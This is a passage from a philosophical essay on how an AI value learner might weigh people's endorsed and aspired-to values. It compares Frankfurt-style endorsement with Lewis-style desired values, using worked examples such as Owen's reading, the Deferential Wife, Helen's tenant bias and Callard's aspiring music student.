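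On this account, judgements about what is worth doing usually come before attitudes towards desires. Owen's reasons for reading novels are also reasons for wanting his desire to read to win out, so his wish to care more about fiction may be a by-product of his view that fiction is worth reading. A learner should look for such views, which Watson would find in what people say about a good and defensible life when they are calm and not deceiving themselves. He warns that some desires influence people's judgements while they last, so what Nora says about cigarettes during a craving is poor evidence if she says the opposite before and after. A learner that gave cigarettes no weight would still have to count her discomfort. Watson accepts that an unsatisfied desire can give a person a reason to get rid of the desire, and Nora could act on that reason with either a nicotine patch or a cigarette.

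Scanlon reaches a similar position with the example of a teacher casting a school play. The teacher hates one pupil's father, and the pleasure the father would take in seeing her in a leading part keeps striking the teacher as a reason to refuse her one. He may disapprove of this vengeful thought, but to answer it he has to judge that the father's pleasure is not a good reason. He can overrule his desire, as the sailor cannot overrule the tide, because the desire already involves a claim about reasons.

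This gives the regress a better stopping place than a decision does. Watson argues that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of other values they hold, so nobody can step outside all of them at once. The weak point is the link between judging something valuable and caring about it. Frankfurt points out that people reasonably take no interest in many things whose value they acknowledge, because those things do not fit into their lives. Owen may think it worthwhile to learn Sanskrit or restore old clocks without being interested in either, and an assistant that filled his evenings with them would be a nuisance. Watson does require that a person's values motivate them to some degree, since a supposed value that never inclined them to act would not really be theirs. That requirement rules out the Sanskrit, but it also counts against a concern that someone wants to have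 but does not feel at all.

For Bratman, in the formulation that Killmister quotes, a person endorses a desire by having a self-governing policy of treating it, or what it is for, as "a justifying consideration" when deciding what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, plans and policies might represent someone better than a passing attitude does because people persist through time, and their plans help to make them more than a sequence of mental states. A learner following this view would look for what Owen plans around and which considerations he lets count week after week, and would give little weight to one remark on a bad evening. Owen can adopt a policy of giving reading some weight on weekdays even while it still bores him, but a wish that he never builds into his plans has no authority on this view.

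Christine Korsgaard argues that a higher-order attitude gets its authority from a *practical identity*, a description under which people value themselves, such as being a parent or a nurse. Someone who notices a desire can ask whether to treat it as a reason, and she reflectively endorses it if acting on it fits who she takes herself to be. A learner would need to know which roles a person would feel she had betrayed if she acted against them. These roles often give people reasons to do things they don't feel like doing. If Nora thought of herself as a good neighbour, she would have a reason to help clean up her street even if it bored her. But if she only wishes she were a good neighbour, she does not yet have the identity that would support this reason.

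David Lewis defined valuing something as desiring to desire it. This requires no existing first-order desire, so Nora can value her neighbours' welfare before she feels anything for them. Lewis's definition is the closest philosophical view to the desired-values rule, but it does not answer Watson's objection, because it does not explain why a second-order desire should represent the person. Taken literally, it also counts too many things as valued. Frankfurt's physician wants to desire a drug, and Stump's Verkhovensky wants to want to gamble so that his friends will like him. The definition could exclude both cases if it covered only desires that people want for their own sake and want to act on. The learner would then have to find out why a person wants each desire.

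Owen's westerns and his wish to care more about fiction show how far the accounts differ.

| Account | What the learner looks for | Westerns | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's satisfaction | Resistance, or efforts to change | Count in full | Counts only as much as he cares now |
| Watson | Calm judgements of worth | Count if he would judge them worthwhile | Counts as far as he judges it worthwhile and it has some grip on him |
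| Bratman | Lasting policies | Count if he lets the liking guide his plans | Counts once he has a policy of reading |
| Korsgaard | Roles in which he values himself | Count if they fit those roles | Counts if he already thinks of himself as a reader |
| Lewis | Desires about desires | Do not count | Counts as far as he wants to care |

Only Frankfurt's account, which is based on satisfaction, supports the endorsement rule unchanged, and only Lewis's supports the desired-values rule. Anyone who adopts the endorsement rule on Frankfurt's grounds must accept that being resigned to a value counts as much as approving of it. The accounts based on judgements, policies and identities support a mixture of the two rules, in which a value can count before a person fully feels it if the person has done more than wish for it. These accounts give a better reason to treat a higher-order attitude as authoritative,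 because each identifies something other than the attitude's rank that could make it the person's own view.

### When the higher attitude is the worse one

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. When he gets the chance to give Jim up, he cannot do it, and he blames himself for being weak. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck acts better than his principles. In her view, he deserves credit because he has come to see Jim as a fellow human being and responds to that, although he does not think of it as a reason.

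A learner that followed either rule on Huck's behalf would help him betray Jim. Huck disowns his sympathy, so the endorsement rule gives it zero weight. He presumably wishes he had the resolve to turn Jim in, so the desired-values rule gives weight to a motive he fortunately lacks. Armstrong's further levels would not help, because Huck has no third-order attitude that favours his sympathy.

Marilyn Friedman argues that lower desires may correct higher principles. Suppose Nora believes that a good daughter spends every Sunday with her mother, and she disowns her wish for a day to herself. After three years the wish is as strong as ever and the Sundays have become tense. Nora may be selfish, but the principle may also ask too much of her. A learner that has given the wish zero weight can no longer take it into account.

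Scanlon gives another reason for taking such attitudes into account. He imagines a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but doesn't think of them when he makes plans with other people. Knowing this, he reminds himself to check. His wife might appreciate the effort and still reasonably regret that he needs to make it. Scanlon thinks people's spontaneous reactions belong to them even when they reject those reactions on reflection.

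Defenders of the hierarchy can reply that they never claimed higher attitudes are wiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on accounts like those of Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman, people govern themselves when their motives fit their own point of view, regardless of where that point of view came from or whether it is well informed. Huck's principles can therefore be both vile and his own. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* makes a related defence, arguing that critics who complain of missing normative foundations often overlook Frankfurt's aim, which was to show how people avoid being passive about what they care about. As for Friedman's point, if Nora's unhappy Sundays lead her to give up her principle, she is still the one who gives it up, because her wish supplies evidence but her reconsidered attitude decides.

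Frankfurt's later work suggests a different reply about Huck. Frankfurt thinks people cannot help caring about some things, whatever they resolve. One example, which Scanlon discusses, is Lord Fawn in Trollope's *The Eustace Diamonds*. Fawn decides to question an estate steward about his fiancée's conduct, but all his feelings revolt and he cannot go on. Frankfurt denies that they revolt against Fawn's will. Huck's inability to betray Jim could be similar. If it is, he cares about Jim more deeply than about the principle he professes, and a learner could not find the authoritative attitude by looking for the highest-order one. It would have to work out what Huck cannot bring himself to do and why, but from the outside his failure to turn Jim in may look much like an addict's failure to refuse a drug.

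These replies are reasonable as accounts of self-government, but they are less helpful to the designer of a learner, because the learner has to act on a person's current attitudes and may act before the person has reconsidered them. The learner can detect that Nora's wish for a free Sunday has lasted three years without deciding whether her principle is right. It could track disowned desires that persist and avoid steps that Nora could not undo if she changed her mind.

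### Two kinds of endorsement

Killmister argues that there are two ways to endorse an attitude and that people often do one without the other. They can regard it as *reasonable*, which requires only that they don't find it irrational, unfitting, morally inappropriate or otherwise at fault by their own standards. They can also treat it as a *reason for action*. Sally, for example, is afraid of flying. She thinks her fear is unreasonable because she knows that planes are far safer than the car she happily drives every day, but when she plans a holiday she treats the fear as decisive and takes the car.

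An attitude can persist after its owner finds fault with it. Killmister gives the example of a science exhibit that invited passers-by to drink from a fountain mounted in a clean, unused toilet bowl. They still felt disgust even as they acknowledged that there was nothing disgusting about it. A learner therefore cannot conclude that a person secretly thinks a reaction is justified just because it persists.

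The Woody Allen puzzle is named after the character Allen plays in his films. The character knows that his neurotic desires have no justification, but he acts on them because he regards them as part of who he is. Killmister argues that standard theories don't account for this ambivalence. The character wants his desires to move him, so he passes Frankfurt's original test, and he treats them as reasons, so he also passes Bratman's. A theory based only on whether he is alienated from his desires would make the opposite mistake, because it would ignore that he acts on what he takes to be reasons. Killmister concludes that the character is more autonomous in one respect and less so in another. Treating his desires as reasons brings his intentions into line with his own view of what to do, but self-government also includes shaping one's attitudes, and his attitudes fall short of his own standards.

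The endorsement rule has a single on/off variable, $e_i$, for each value, and Sally's case shows that one may not be enough. Her assistant will book a flight if it disregards every attitude she considers unreasonable, but it will plan a drive if it disregards only the attitudes she refuses to treat as reasons. The drive seems right, because she has decided to let her fear of flying count even though she considers it unreasonable.

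Even a refusal to act on a desire can mean different things. Killmister distinguishes a desire that other reasons outweigh from one that a person *brackets*, or gives no weight at all. Someone may choose to finish some work instead of going to the pub, yet still give some weight to the wish to go. Someone who suddenly wants a snack cake she does not enjoy, because she has just heard its advertising jingle, may decide that the desire gives her no reason to eat one. The endorsement rule's weight of zero is appropriate for the snack cake desire, but it would be too low for the wish to go to the pub and for the desires of those unwilling addicts who find the drug desirable but think that their health and jobs matter more.

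The desired-values rule has a similar difficulty, because finding an attitude reasonable is different from wanting to keep it. Killmister points out that people may prefer to be without an unpleasant fear that they consider reasonable. People also don't always want to lose a fear they find unreasonable. Suppose Sally calls her fear of flying irrational but still drives instead. If she drives only to spare herself distress, she would probably welcome a course for nervous flyers. But if she regards the fear as an important part of who she is, the course would threaten something she wants to keep.

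## Deferring to endorsed values

Under the endorsement rule, Owen's assistant gives him an evening with his family and leaves it to him whether he ever comes to care more about fiction.

### The case for the rule

Owen will spend the evening as the person he is now, who enjoys being with his children. He would like to become a keen reader, but he may never become one. If the assistant plans the evening for a keen reader, Owen will be bored.

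The rule also leaves less to guess. Owen's behaviour helps to reveal how much he cares about things now, but it shows much less about how much he would like to care about things he has never done. Mistakes tend to cost less too. If the assistant fails to notice that Owen disowns his interest in videos, he gets the videos, as he would have done without an assistant. If it wrongly credits him with a wish to care about opera at a weight of 6, he gets an opera. (The endorsement rule does have one expensive mistake, which is to take a passing grumble for a disavowal and strike out something he wants to keep.)

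Philosophers have long used endorsement to defend people's choices against paternalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin wanted to explain which decisions deserve protection from interference. People may hesitate to honour a choice that someone makes out of weakness, against his better judgement, but they are readier to protect one that fits his considered values, even if they would have chosen differently. The endorsement rule likewise gives the unwilling addict's craving no weight, and it lets nobody else decide which of a person's desires to exclude. For example, it has no variable for a designer's opinion that Owen wastes his evenings on his family.

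The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that this neutrality about content attracts many feminist philosophers because it lets a preference for care and dependence count as much as a preference for self-reliance. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women acknowledge that seclusion severely limits their education and movement, but they value the propriety and standing that veiling signifies. An assistant that dismissed these values would be overruling people who had already weighed them against those limits.

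### Endorsement produced by circumstances

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his craving, so a learner that defers to endorsed values orders the drug. A defender of this rule can accept that for someone who knows what the drug does and prefers that life. It is harder to accept if the drug itself produced the delight. The rule doesn't require the learner to check for this, because an endorsement counts whatever its source.

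The political theorist Jon Elster made the general problem famous with a fable about a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are too sour to want. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*, an unconscious process in which people adjust what they want to what they can get. It differs from learning, as when a fox tastes the grapes and finds them sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, Elster aims the fable at utilitarian theory, which implies that the fox loses nothing by going without grapes. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he expected not to get them, so it is hard to justify denying him the grapes on the basis of his opinion. The preface to the reissue of Elster's *Sour Grapes* considers the extreme case. If preferences adapted without end, any policy would satisfy them, so the advice to satisfy people's preferences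 would give no reason to choose one policy over another.

The fable poses another problem for a value learner because the fox has no desire for grapes that he could endorse or disown. The endorsement rule can only remove values, so it can't restore one that adaptation has already removed. Suppose an assistant has ten bunches to share between the fox, who values a bunch at 0, and a crow, who values one at 1. The crow gets all ten. If the assistant asks about the fox's higher-order attitudes, he will presumably say that he is glad not to crave sour fruit. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that people's preferences also adapt, so a system that follows them may act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

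In other cases, a person has the adapted value and approves of it. The philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a *Deferential Wife*, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She willingly moves to a new city for his job and counts her own friendships as insignificant. He does not defer to her in other matters. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. Andrea Westlund observes that she seems to have no mixed feelings about this, so she apparently identifies with her deference as wholeheartedly as Frankfurt's account requires. Suppose she consults an assistant about the move. She gives her husband's career a weight of 9 and her friends a weight of 1, and disowns neither. The assistant recommends moving, which accurately reflects her values.

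The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) describes a similar woman, who grew up believing that women ought to be subordinate and who judges, on reflection, that she leads a good life. Her upbringing gave her both the role and the standard by which she assesses it. Her approval is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a learner starts with even odds that deference is a value she would have formed with other lives open to her. If she would approve of it with probability 0.9 in that case and 0.3 otherwise, her approval raises the odds to 75 per cent. But an upbringing that instils deference also teaches people to approve of it, so the lower figure may really be 0.85. Then her approval hardly moves the estimate:

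$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.85}\approx 0.51$$

Even so, the learner cannot rule out that her approval reflects what she cares about. Marilyn Friedman considers women who stay in abusive marriages because of religious or moral norms. She thinks that choices made under coercion are less likely to reflect what people really care about, but sometimes still do.

### Values that approve of themselves

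The difficulty also has sources other than oppression. People judge each of their values by other values they hold, so they usually find the whole set quite acceptable. An ambitious man who wonders whether he is too ambitious will probably ask whether his ambition is getting him anywhere. John Stuart Mill saw the same thing in his contemporaries' opinions about women. He complains in *The Subjection of Women* (reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook) that a deep enough feeling survives the defeat of the arguments for it because it keeps producing "fresh intrenchments of argument" to replace them.

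People can't review values they have never noticed. Suppose Helen lets out flats, and her assistant learns from her past decisions which applicants she favours. It finds that she gives some weight to English-sounding surnames. She doesn't know she does this, so she has never disowned it, and the endorsement rule leaves unexamined weights as they are. The assistant would therefore apply her prejudice more consistently than she ever did. Armstrong's scheme treats a factor as a bias only if the person's higher-order preferences reject it, so it would need to work out that Helen would reject this one. The simplest repair is to show her the pattern and ask whether she endorses it. If she rejects it, the assistant can set the weight to zero. A learner that uses the endorsement rule should probably do this routinely for any factor that affects other people. It won't help if a landlord sees the same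 pattern and rationalises it by claiming that these tenants are more reliable.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI that anchors people to their present values may prevent the experiences through which they would have grown. In its model, stronger anchoring to past preferences lowers the utility of a whole population, although faster updating may offset part of the loss. This result counts mainly against a learner with an outdated picture of the person, and the endorsement rule doesn't require one. But faster updating doesn't help if the AI prevents the person from changing in the first place. If Nora's assistant picks the film every Saturday, she may never spend a morning with her neighbours and so never come to like them.

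### Asking how a value came about

A person's present approval of her desires cannot be used to detect whether a hypnotist has tampered with her higher-order desires as well as her lower-order ones. The philosopher John Christman therefore adds a condition on how a desire developed. In his 1991 version, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. In his 2009 version, the test is whether she would be alienated from the desire if she reflected critically on how it arose. She is alienated from a desire if she judges it negatively or has negative feelings about it.

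The change of wording matters when people endorse a desire but not the means that forced it on them. Suppose a girl's parents made her practise the piano, she fought every lesson, and she now loves to play. Her love of music fails the older test because she resisted, but it passes the newer one because she can resent the lessons without being alienated from the music. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this kind of case as a difficulty for Christman's model. The fox's opinion of the grapes might fail the newer test, if he would be embarrassed to learn that the height of the vine had settled it.

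It is less likely to catch the Deferential Wife. If she learned that her mother and teachers had trained her to defer, she might well be grateful to them. Paul Benson raised this objection to Christman's earlier test, using the case of an eighteen-year-old student. She does well at college and has plenty of friends, but she feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money trying to acquire it. Benson argues that she has absorbed the norms behind her efforts so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had been aware of absorbing them.

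To apply Christman's condition, a learner would have to know how a value formed, often in childhood and with no record. It would also have to predict how the person would react to learning the true history, and judge whether she was reflecting well enough for that reaction to count. It could learn none of this from a year of shopping orders. It also can't discount a value just because other people shaped it. *Recommended Selves* points out that nobody is born with second-order desires, and according to the 2026 paper, people define them over a lifetime.

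Alfred Mele's best-known case of implanted values, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), does not involve gradual upbringing. Ann is a philosopher who works very long hours and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but has thought carefully about her life and values other things more. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace her values with copies of Ann's. Beth is now devoted to philosophy and endorses her devotion. A learner that followed the endorsement rule would schedule weekend work for both women. Mele denies that Beth is autonomous with respect to her new values, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life.

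If Beth learned what the dean had done, she might not mind, because by her current standards he did her a favour. She could then pass Christman's later test but still fail Mele's, which depends on the mechanism and not on her reaction to it. The learner would also need to know who arranged the change. MIT lecture notes contrast a desire that a hypnotist implants against someone's will with a smoker who pays a hypnotist to stop him wanting cigarettes. The method may be the same, but the smoker asked for the change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) is more directly relevant to an AI learner, since it is about preferences that an AI system has itself induced.

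Mele's approach works best for sudden interference with an adult. A small child has few capacities for evaluation that anyone could bypass, so it is unclear whether the wife's upbringing is acceptable or whether nearly everybody's is suspect. Even if the learner establishes that Beth's devotion to philosophy is not her own, discarding the implanted values leaves it very little to serve, because the brainwashers also removed what she used to care about. Trying to restore her old values against her present wishes would treat her much as the dean did. A historical test can therefore give the learner a reason to distrust a value, but the endorsement rule does not specify what to follow instead.

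### Strong and weak endorsement

The endorsement rule uses *weak endorsement*, which requires only that a person not repudiate a value. A designer might instead require *strong endorsement*, where the person must positively approve of the value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a similar ambiguity in the idea of identifying with a desire. If identifying with a desire only means acknowledging it, people can identify with their addictions. If it means approving of the desire, the test excludes many authentic traits that people don't fully approve of. Weak endorsement falls between the two, because it excludes an addiction that the person rejects but keeps a competitive streak that Owen merely puts up with.

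Weak endorsement also keeps values that people hold out of resignation. Martha Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband abused her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She accepted her situation without approving of it.

| Value | Owner's attitude | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's attachment to his family | Approves | Kept | Kept |
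| Owen's liking for westerns | Has none | Dropped | Kept |
| Owen's competitive streak | Puts up with it | Dropped | Kept |
| Owen's interest in short videos | Repudiates | Dropped | Dropped |
| Vasanti's preference for staying married | Resigned | Dropped | Kept |
| The willing addict's craving | Approves | Kept | Kept |
| The Deferential Wife's deference | Approves | Kept | Kept |

Strong endorsement would exclude most of what an ordinary person likes or cares about. Suppose Owen listed forty such things. He might approve of nine, put up with three, want to be rid of two, and never have formed a view about the other twenty-six. Strong endorsement would keep only the nine he approves of, while weak endorsement would keep the thirty-eight he doesn't want to be rid of. The assistant could ask him about the twenty-six, but he would probably give answers like "I suppose westerns are fine." If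 such answers count as approval, the strong test gives nearly the same result as the weak one, but requires a lot of tedious questions.

The strong test also excludes the wrong attitudes. It excludes Owen's preference for westerns but keeps the wife's deference and the willing addict's craving, because the wife and the addict approve of these attitudes as positively as anyone could. Resignation is the one troubling attitude it excludes, and even there it gives poor guidance. If a learner excluded Vasanti's preference for staying because she did not approve of it, it might plan a departure that she had not chosen and could not afford. She hates the violence and believes she has no alternative. A learner can give her hatred of the violence full weight and question the belief by looking for an income or somewhere safe to live. The weak version allows this, provided the learner searches beyond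 the options she thinks she has. It is the better default, and it also fits Frankfurt's idea that a person can be satisfied with a desire without having approved of it.

### Whether endorsement needs a standard for content

*Substantive* theorists of autonomy conclude that refining endorsement will never be enough, because a theory also has to include some values of its own. Strong substantive accounts rule out certain preferences because of their content. For Hill, the Deferential Wife fails to respect herself as a moral equal. Susan Babbitt argues that full information, sound reasoning and a vivid imagination might not change the wife's mind, and that she would need something more like a conversion, because seeing herself as inferior to men is part of who she is.

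Weakly substantive accounts place no limits on what an autonomous person may prefer, but they require her to have certain attitudes towards herself. Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a physician she trusts, treats her as mentally unstable. Because the medical establishment seems to support him, she does not resist, and she loses her sense of her own worth although her reasoning is intact. Benson holds that she lacks autonomy until she again regards herself as fit to answer for what she does. Marina Oshana looks at people's circumstances. In her view, the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she *is* subservient, whether or not she wants to be. *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen 2020) gives priority to a person's capacity to recognise and pursue what really matters, and treats the authenticity of her attitudes as secondary.

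The most direct way to build a standard for content into a learner is to multiply each value by a further factor $g_i$, between 0 and 1, which the designer sets:

$$E'(x)=\sum_i g_i\,e_i\,c_i\,s_i(x)$$

If the designer gives deference a factor of 0.1 and friendship a factor of 1, the weight on the husband's career falls from 9 to 0.9. The weight on the wife's friends remains 1, which is now higher, so the assistant advises her to stay. It has then given her the designer's opinion about what to do with her life. The same factors could apply to millions of users at once, including the Pirzadi women, whose reasons for accepting seclusion are nothing like hers.

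Critics of substantive accounts make a similar complaint about the philosophy. They argue that these accounts confuse governing oneself with choosing correctly and invite paternalism, and that it is disrespectful to contradict a competent woman about what matters in her own life. Some defenders reply that a little substantive content does no harm if reasonable people with different outlooks could all accept it. Knutzen argues that accounts based on a person's capacities need not conflict with liberal commitments either. Deciding that a value is not fully someone's own also does not settle what anyone may do about it. The assistant could leave the wife's weights alone and use $g_i$ only to decide when to slow down, for instance by asking about her friends before she signs a lease.

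Westlund offers a test that doesn't require a list of approved values. She compares two women who both accept subordination on fundamentalist grounds, and counts as self-governing only the one who is prepared to respond to critics, even if they don't convince her. An assistant could ask the Deferential Wife why the move is a good idea and notice whether she gives her own reasons or repeats her husband's. The student would be harder to catch this way because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who have embraced oppressive norms are often confident enough to defend them.

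*Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (Walsh 2023) explains how deference can be compatible with autonomy by treating autonomy as something that extends over time and into the future. On that view, the assistant could help the wife to move, keep in touch with her friends and hold some money in her own name, so that she could stop deferring if she ever wanted to. The designer would still have decided that this freedom matters without the wife asking for it, but that imposes much less on her than cutting her deference to a tenth.

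## Deferring to desired values

The endorsement rule can remove values a person already has but can't add new ones, and people often want to gain values they lack. They may want to care about strangers as well as friends, or to love a kind of music they don't yet enjoy. A learner that serves only their present values can't help them with this.

### The case for the rule

Even losing a prejudice can take more than subtraction. Helen can disown her preference for tenants with English-sounding surnames, but she may also want to be curious about the people she used to turn away, and setting a weight to zero can't make her curious. (A wish to be better people also figures in extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.)

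In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2018) uses *aspiration* to mean the work of coming to care about something new. People who aspire take classes, copy mentors, repeat exercises without knowing in advance what getting them right would be like, and pretend, even to themselves, to enjoy work that they don't. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells her main example with two students in a music class. Brad wants a good grade and would happily get it without learning what anyone sees in music. Jane wants the grade too, but she also wants to value music for its own sake, and she would refuse any shortcut to the grade that didn't help her value it. She doesn't value music that way yet. She may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, and she can't say to her own satisfaction what she expects from the class.

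Suppose Brad and Jane both ask an assistant for help with this week's symphony. It can send them a summary that covers the exam questions, or set aside an hour for them to listen. The summary scores 0.9 for the grade and 0 for music, while listening scores 0.7 for the grade and 1 for music. Both students give the grade a weight of 5. Brad gives music a weight of 0 and Jane gives it 0.5, but she would like to give music 6 and the grade 3.

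| | Summary | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Brad, endorsement rule | **4.5** | 3.5 |
| Jane, endorsement rule | **4.5** | 4 |
| Jane, desired-values rule | 2.7 | **8.1** |

The endorsement rule sends Jane the kind of shortcut she would refuse. (It still does so, by 2.7 to 2.6, if the assistant counts the grade at the 3 she would like.)

The assistant could make matters worse by taking more notice of Jane's attitudes. Callard told Richard Marshall in an interview that aspirants are embarrassed that grades and appearances matter to them. If the assistant treats Jane's embarrassment as disavowal and gives the grade no weight, only her 0.5 for music counts in favour of the symphony, and she spends the evening at the cinema. The motives that embarrass her are currently what get her into the concert hall. Callard's would-be music lover seems to know this, since she arranges to meet a friend at the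 symphony so that she can't back out and see a film.

According to Callard, approval could not have given Jane the new value anyway. If someone with exactly three values asks whether the first is worth having, she will judge it partly by that very value. She can ask instead whether a person with only the other two should adopt it, but she is not that person, so the answer doesn't tell her what she should value. She can also check how well all three fit together. A feminist might conclude in this way that she ought to care about a form of political activism that doesn't interest her. But she can accept that conclusion and still not care, because valuing something takes feeling and motivation as well as judgement. Callard observes that judging that one ought to feel something doesn't even tend to produce the feeling.

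Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson about where new values come from. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, she is only working out what she was committed to all along. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or from outside, and the change is not her own doing. Callard replies that people often have an inkling of a value they don't fully grasp. Someone who happens to be in Osaka may eat a few astonishing meals and then spend years learning to make distinctions that he couldn't taste at first. Callard calls his reasons along the way *proleptic*, meaning that one side of them appeals to him now, such as looking cultured, while only the person he is trying to become will fully understand the other.

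On this account, his efforts should be judged by the standards of the later self he is trying to live up to. His present self is "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority". This is a good reason to serve values that people don't have yet. But it also undermines the formula for $D$, because Jane chose her target of 6 before she could hear much in the music. A learner should treat her $t_i$ as a first guess and expect her to revise it.

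Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. He used to detest running but wanted to enjoy it, and he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge. Running got easier, he noticed new things to like about it, such as the control he had over his fatigue, and he came to love it for its own sake. He argues that he had enough ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and that only their balance changed. If he is right, a learner can represent aspiration with the weights it already has, but it would still need the desired-values rule for people whose ordinary reasons are too weak. If fresh air and a challenge are worth 3 to someone and an evening on the sofa is worth 4, a learner following the endorsement rule would favor the sofa, however much she would like to be a runner.

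### Did Scrooge gain a new value?

Some desired values may turn out to be more specific versions of goals a person already has, rather than new goals. Petersen describes Ebenezer Scrooge's change of heart in *A Christmas Carol* in two ways. In the first, Scrooge's final goal changes from hoarding wealth to something like spreading good cheer. In the second, he always had the vague goal of increasing his own happiness and discovers he was wrong about how to achieve it. Petersen links the second description to *specificationism*, the view that people can reason about their final ends by filling in the abstract ones. Petersen is content to call the change learning under either description, since he is asking how a system could learn a final goal at all.

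A value learner has to choose between the two descriptions of Scrooge's values, because they lead to different actions. If hoarding is a value in its own right with a weight of 9, and generosity has a weight of 0, then under the endorsement rule the learner should help Scrooge hoard. If happiness has the weight of 9 instead, and hoarding serves it at 0.2 and giving at 0.8, then giving scores 7.2 and hoarding 1.8 under the same rule. The learner would then give to the Cratchits on Scrooge's behalf, even though he still dismisses Christmas as humbug.

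The second reading makes the two rules more similar, but it gives the learner a lot of discretion. Nearly everyone wants to be happy, so a learner that treated people's other values as guesses about what would make them happy could override any of those values on the grounds that its own guess was better.

Callard suggests a way to tell specification from aspiration. Someone who wants an entertaining evening, but hasn't decided what kind, knows that he should finish his work first, because he won't enjoy any kind of evening with unfinished work on his mind. He knows why he is finishing his work even though he doesn't know what he will do afterwards. An aspirant is less sure of her reasons. If someone asks why she bought a bus pass to get to her music class, she will have to admit that she doesn't really know, because she has the same uncertainty about why she is taking the class. She also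 relies on other people to tell her how she is doing.

Owen could be in either position. If he wants to unwind and thinks novels might help him do that better than videos, he is specifying a value he already holds, and the endorsement rule can count a good novel as serving that value. If he suspects that novels offer something he is missing, he is closer to an aspirant, and only the desired-values rule gives that suspicion appropriate weight.

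In the interview, Callard also says that a new desire can be the fullest expression of an old one without being a way to satisfy it. For example, Alcibiades wants to rule the world, and Socrates tries to show him that he really wants wisdom. Some people may well change like this. But Alcibiades has to see this for himself, and until he does, he could fairly complain if he asked an assistant for ships and it gave him a reading list instead.

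The overall coherence that Petersen appeals to is a poor guide for aspirants because, as Callard says, pursuing a new value can take people away from much of what they currently care about. A learner that sought overall coherence might well advise Jane to drop the class.

Scrooge is an awkward example of a desired value because at first he has no wish to be generous that a learner could follow. The first hint of such a wish comes when the Ghost of Christmas Past shows him his younger self as a lonely schoolboy, and he says he would like to have given something to a boy who sang a carol at his door. From then on, a learner using the desired-values rule has a wish to follow.

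### Wanting a desire without wanting to act on it

The physician in Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* shows why a learner can't simply serve whatever people wish they wanted. He wants to have a real inclination to take a drug, not just the sensations of craving it. But Frankfurt points out that giving him the drug would satisfy no desire he now has.

Ordinary moral wishes can also be wishes to have a desire without acting on it, though Frankfurt treats such wishes as a curiosity. In *Free Will XII*, a set of lecture notes, Holton imagines wishing that he wanted to give all his money to charity, because the desire would show him to be an excellent person, while thinking it would be terrible if he gave the money away. This sounds very much like a wish to care more about strangers, which is one of the best examples in the rule's favour. Yet a learner that followed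 the desire he wishes he had would give away all his money.

The rule therefore needs a condition. It should count a desired value only if the person wants that value to move them to act, which is what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition:

$$D'(x)=\sum_i v_i\,t_i\,s_i(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the person wants value $i$ to guide what they do and 0 otherwise. Frankfurt's definition is too strict because it requires the person to have the desire already. It would include Owen's wish to care more about fiction but exclude Nora's wish to care about her neighbours.

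Frankfurt allows a possible exception in a footnote. A man might admire someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves her. He doesn't know what that desire is, so he need not already have it. Frankfurt calls such cases non-standard and doesn't pursue them, but they look a lot like aspiration, since Callard's aspirants also imitate people whose values they can't yet appreciate first-hand. For a value learner, it seems enough that Nora wants a concern for her neighbours to guide her once she has it.

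Under this condition, an assistant may act as if people already had the values they want to have, except in the cases of the physician and Holton's reluctant philanthropist. The assistant may help even the physician acquire the desire he wants, as long as it also helps him keep the drug out of reach. He could hardly object to an assistant that only preserved his chance to acquire the desire.

### Wants with the wrong source

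People can also want a value to move them for reasons that have little to do with the value itself. Holton mentions Jeanette Kennett's example of someone who wants to want strawberries because it would be socially useful. The learner should focus on her reason, which is that she values getting on with others. She already holds that value, so the endorsement rule can weigh strawberries against other ways of serving it. The same goes for someone who cares about his health and joins a gym hoping to develop a taste for exercise. There is nothing wrong with this kind of change, which Callard calls *self-cultivation*.

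One way to detect such a want is to imagine the person getting the benefit without the value. If the school gave Brad and Jane an A today, Brad would stop coming to class, but Jane would keep coming. It would be a mistake to disqualify her just because she would also like an A.

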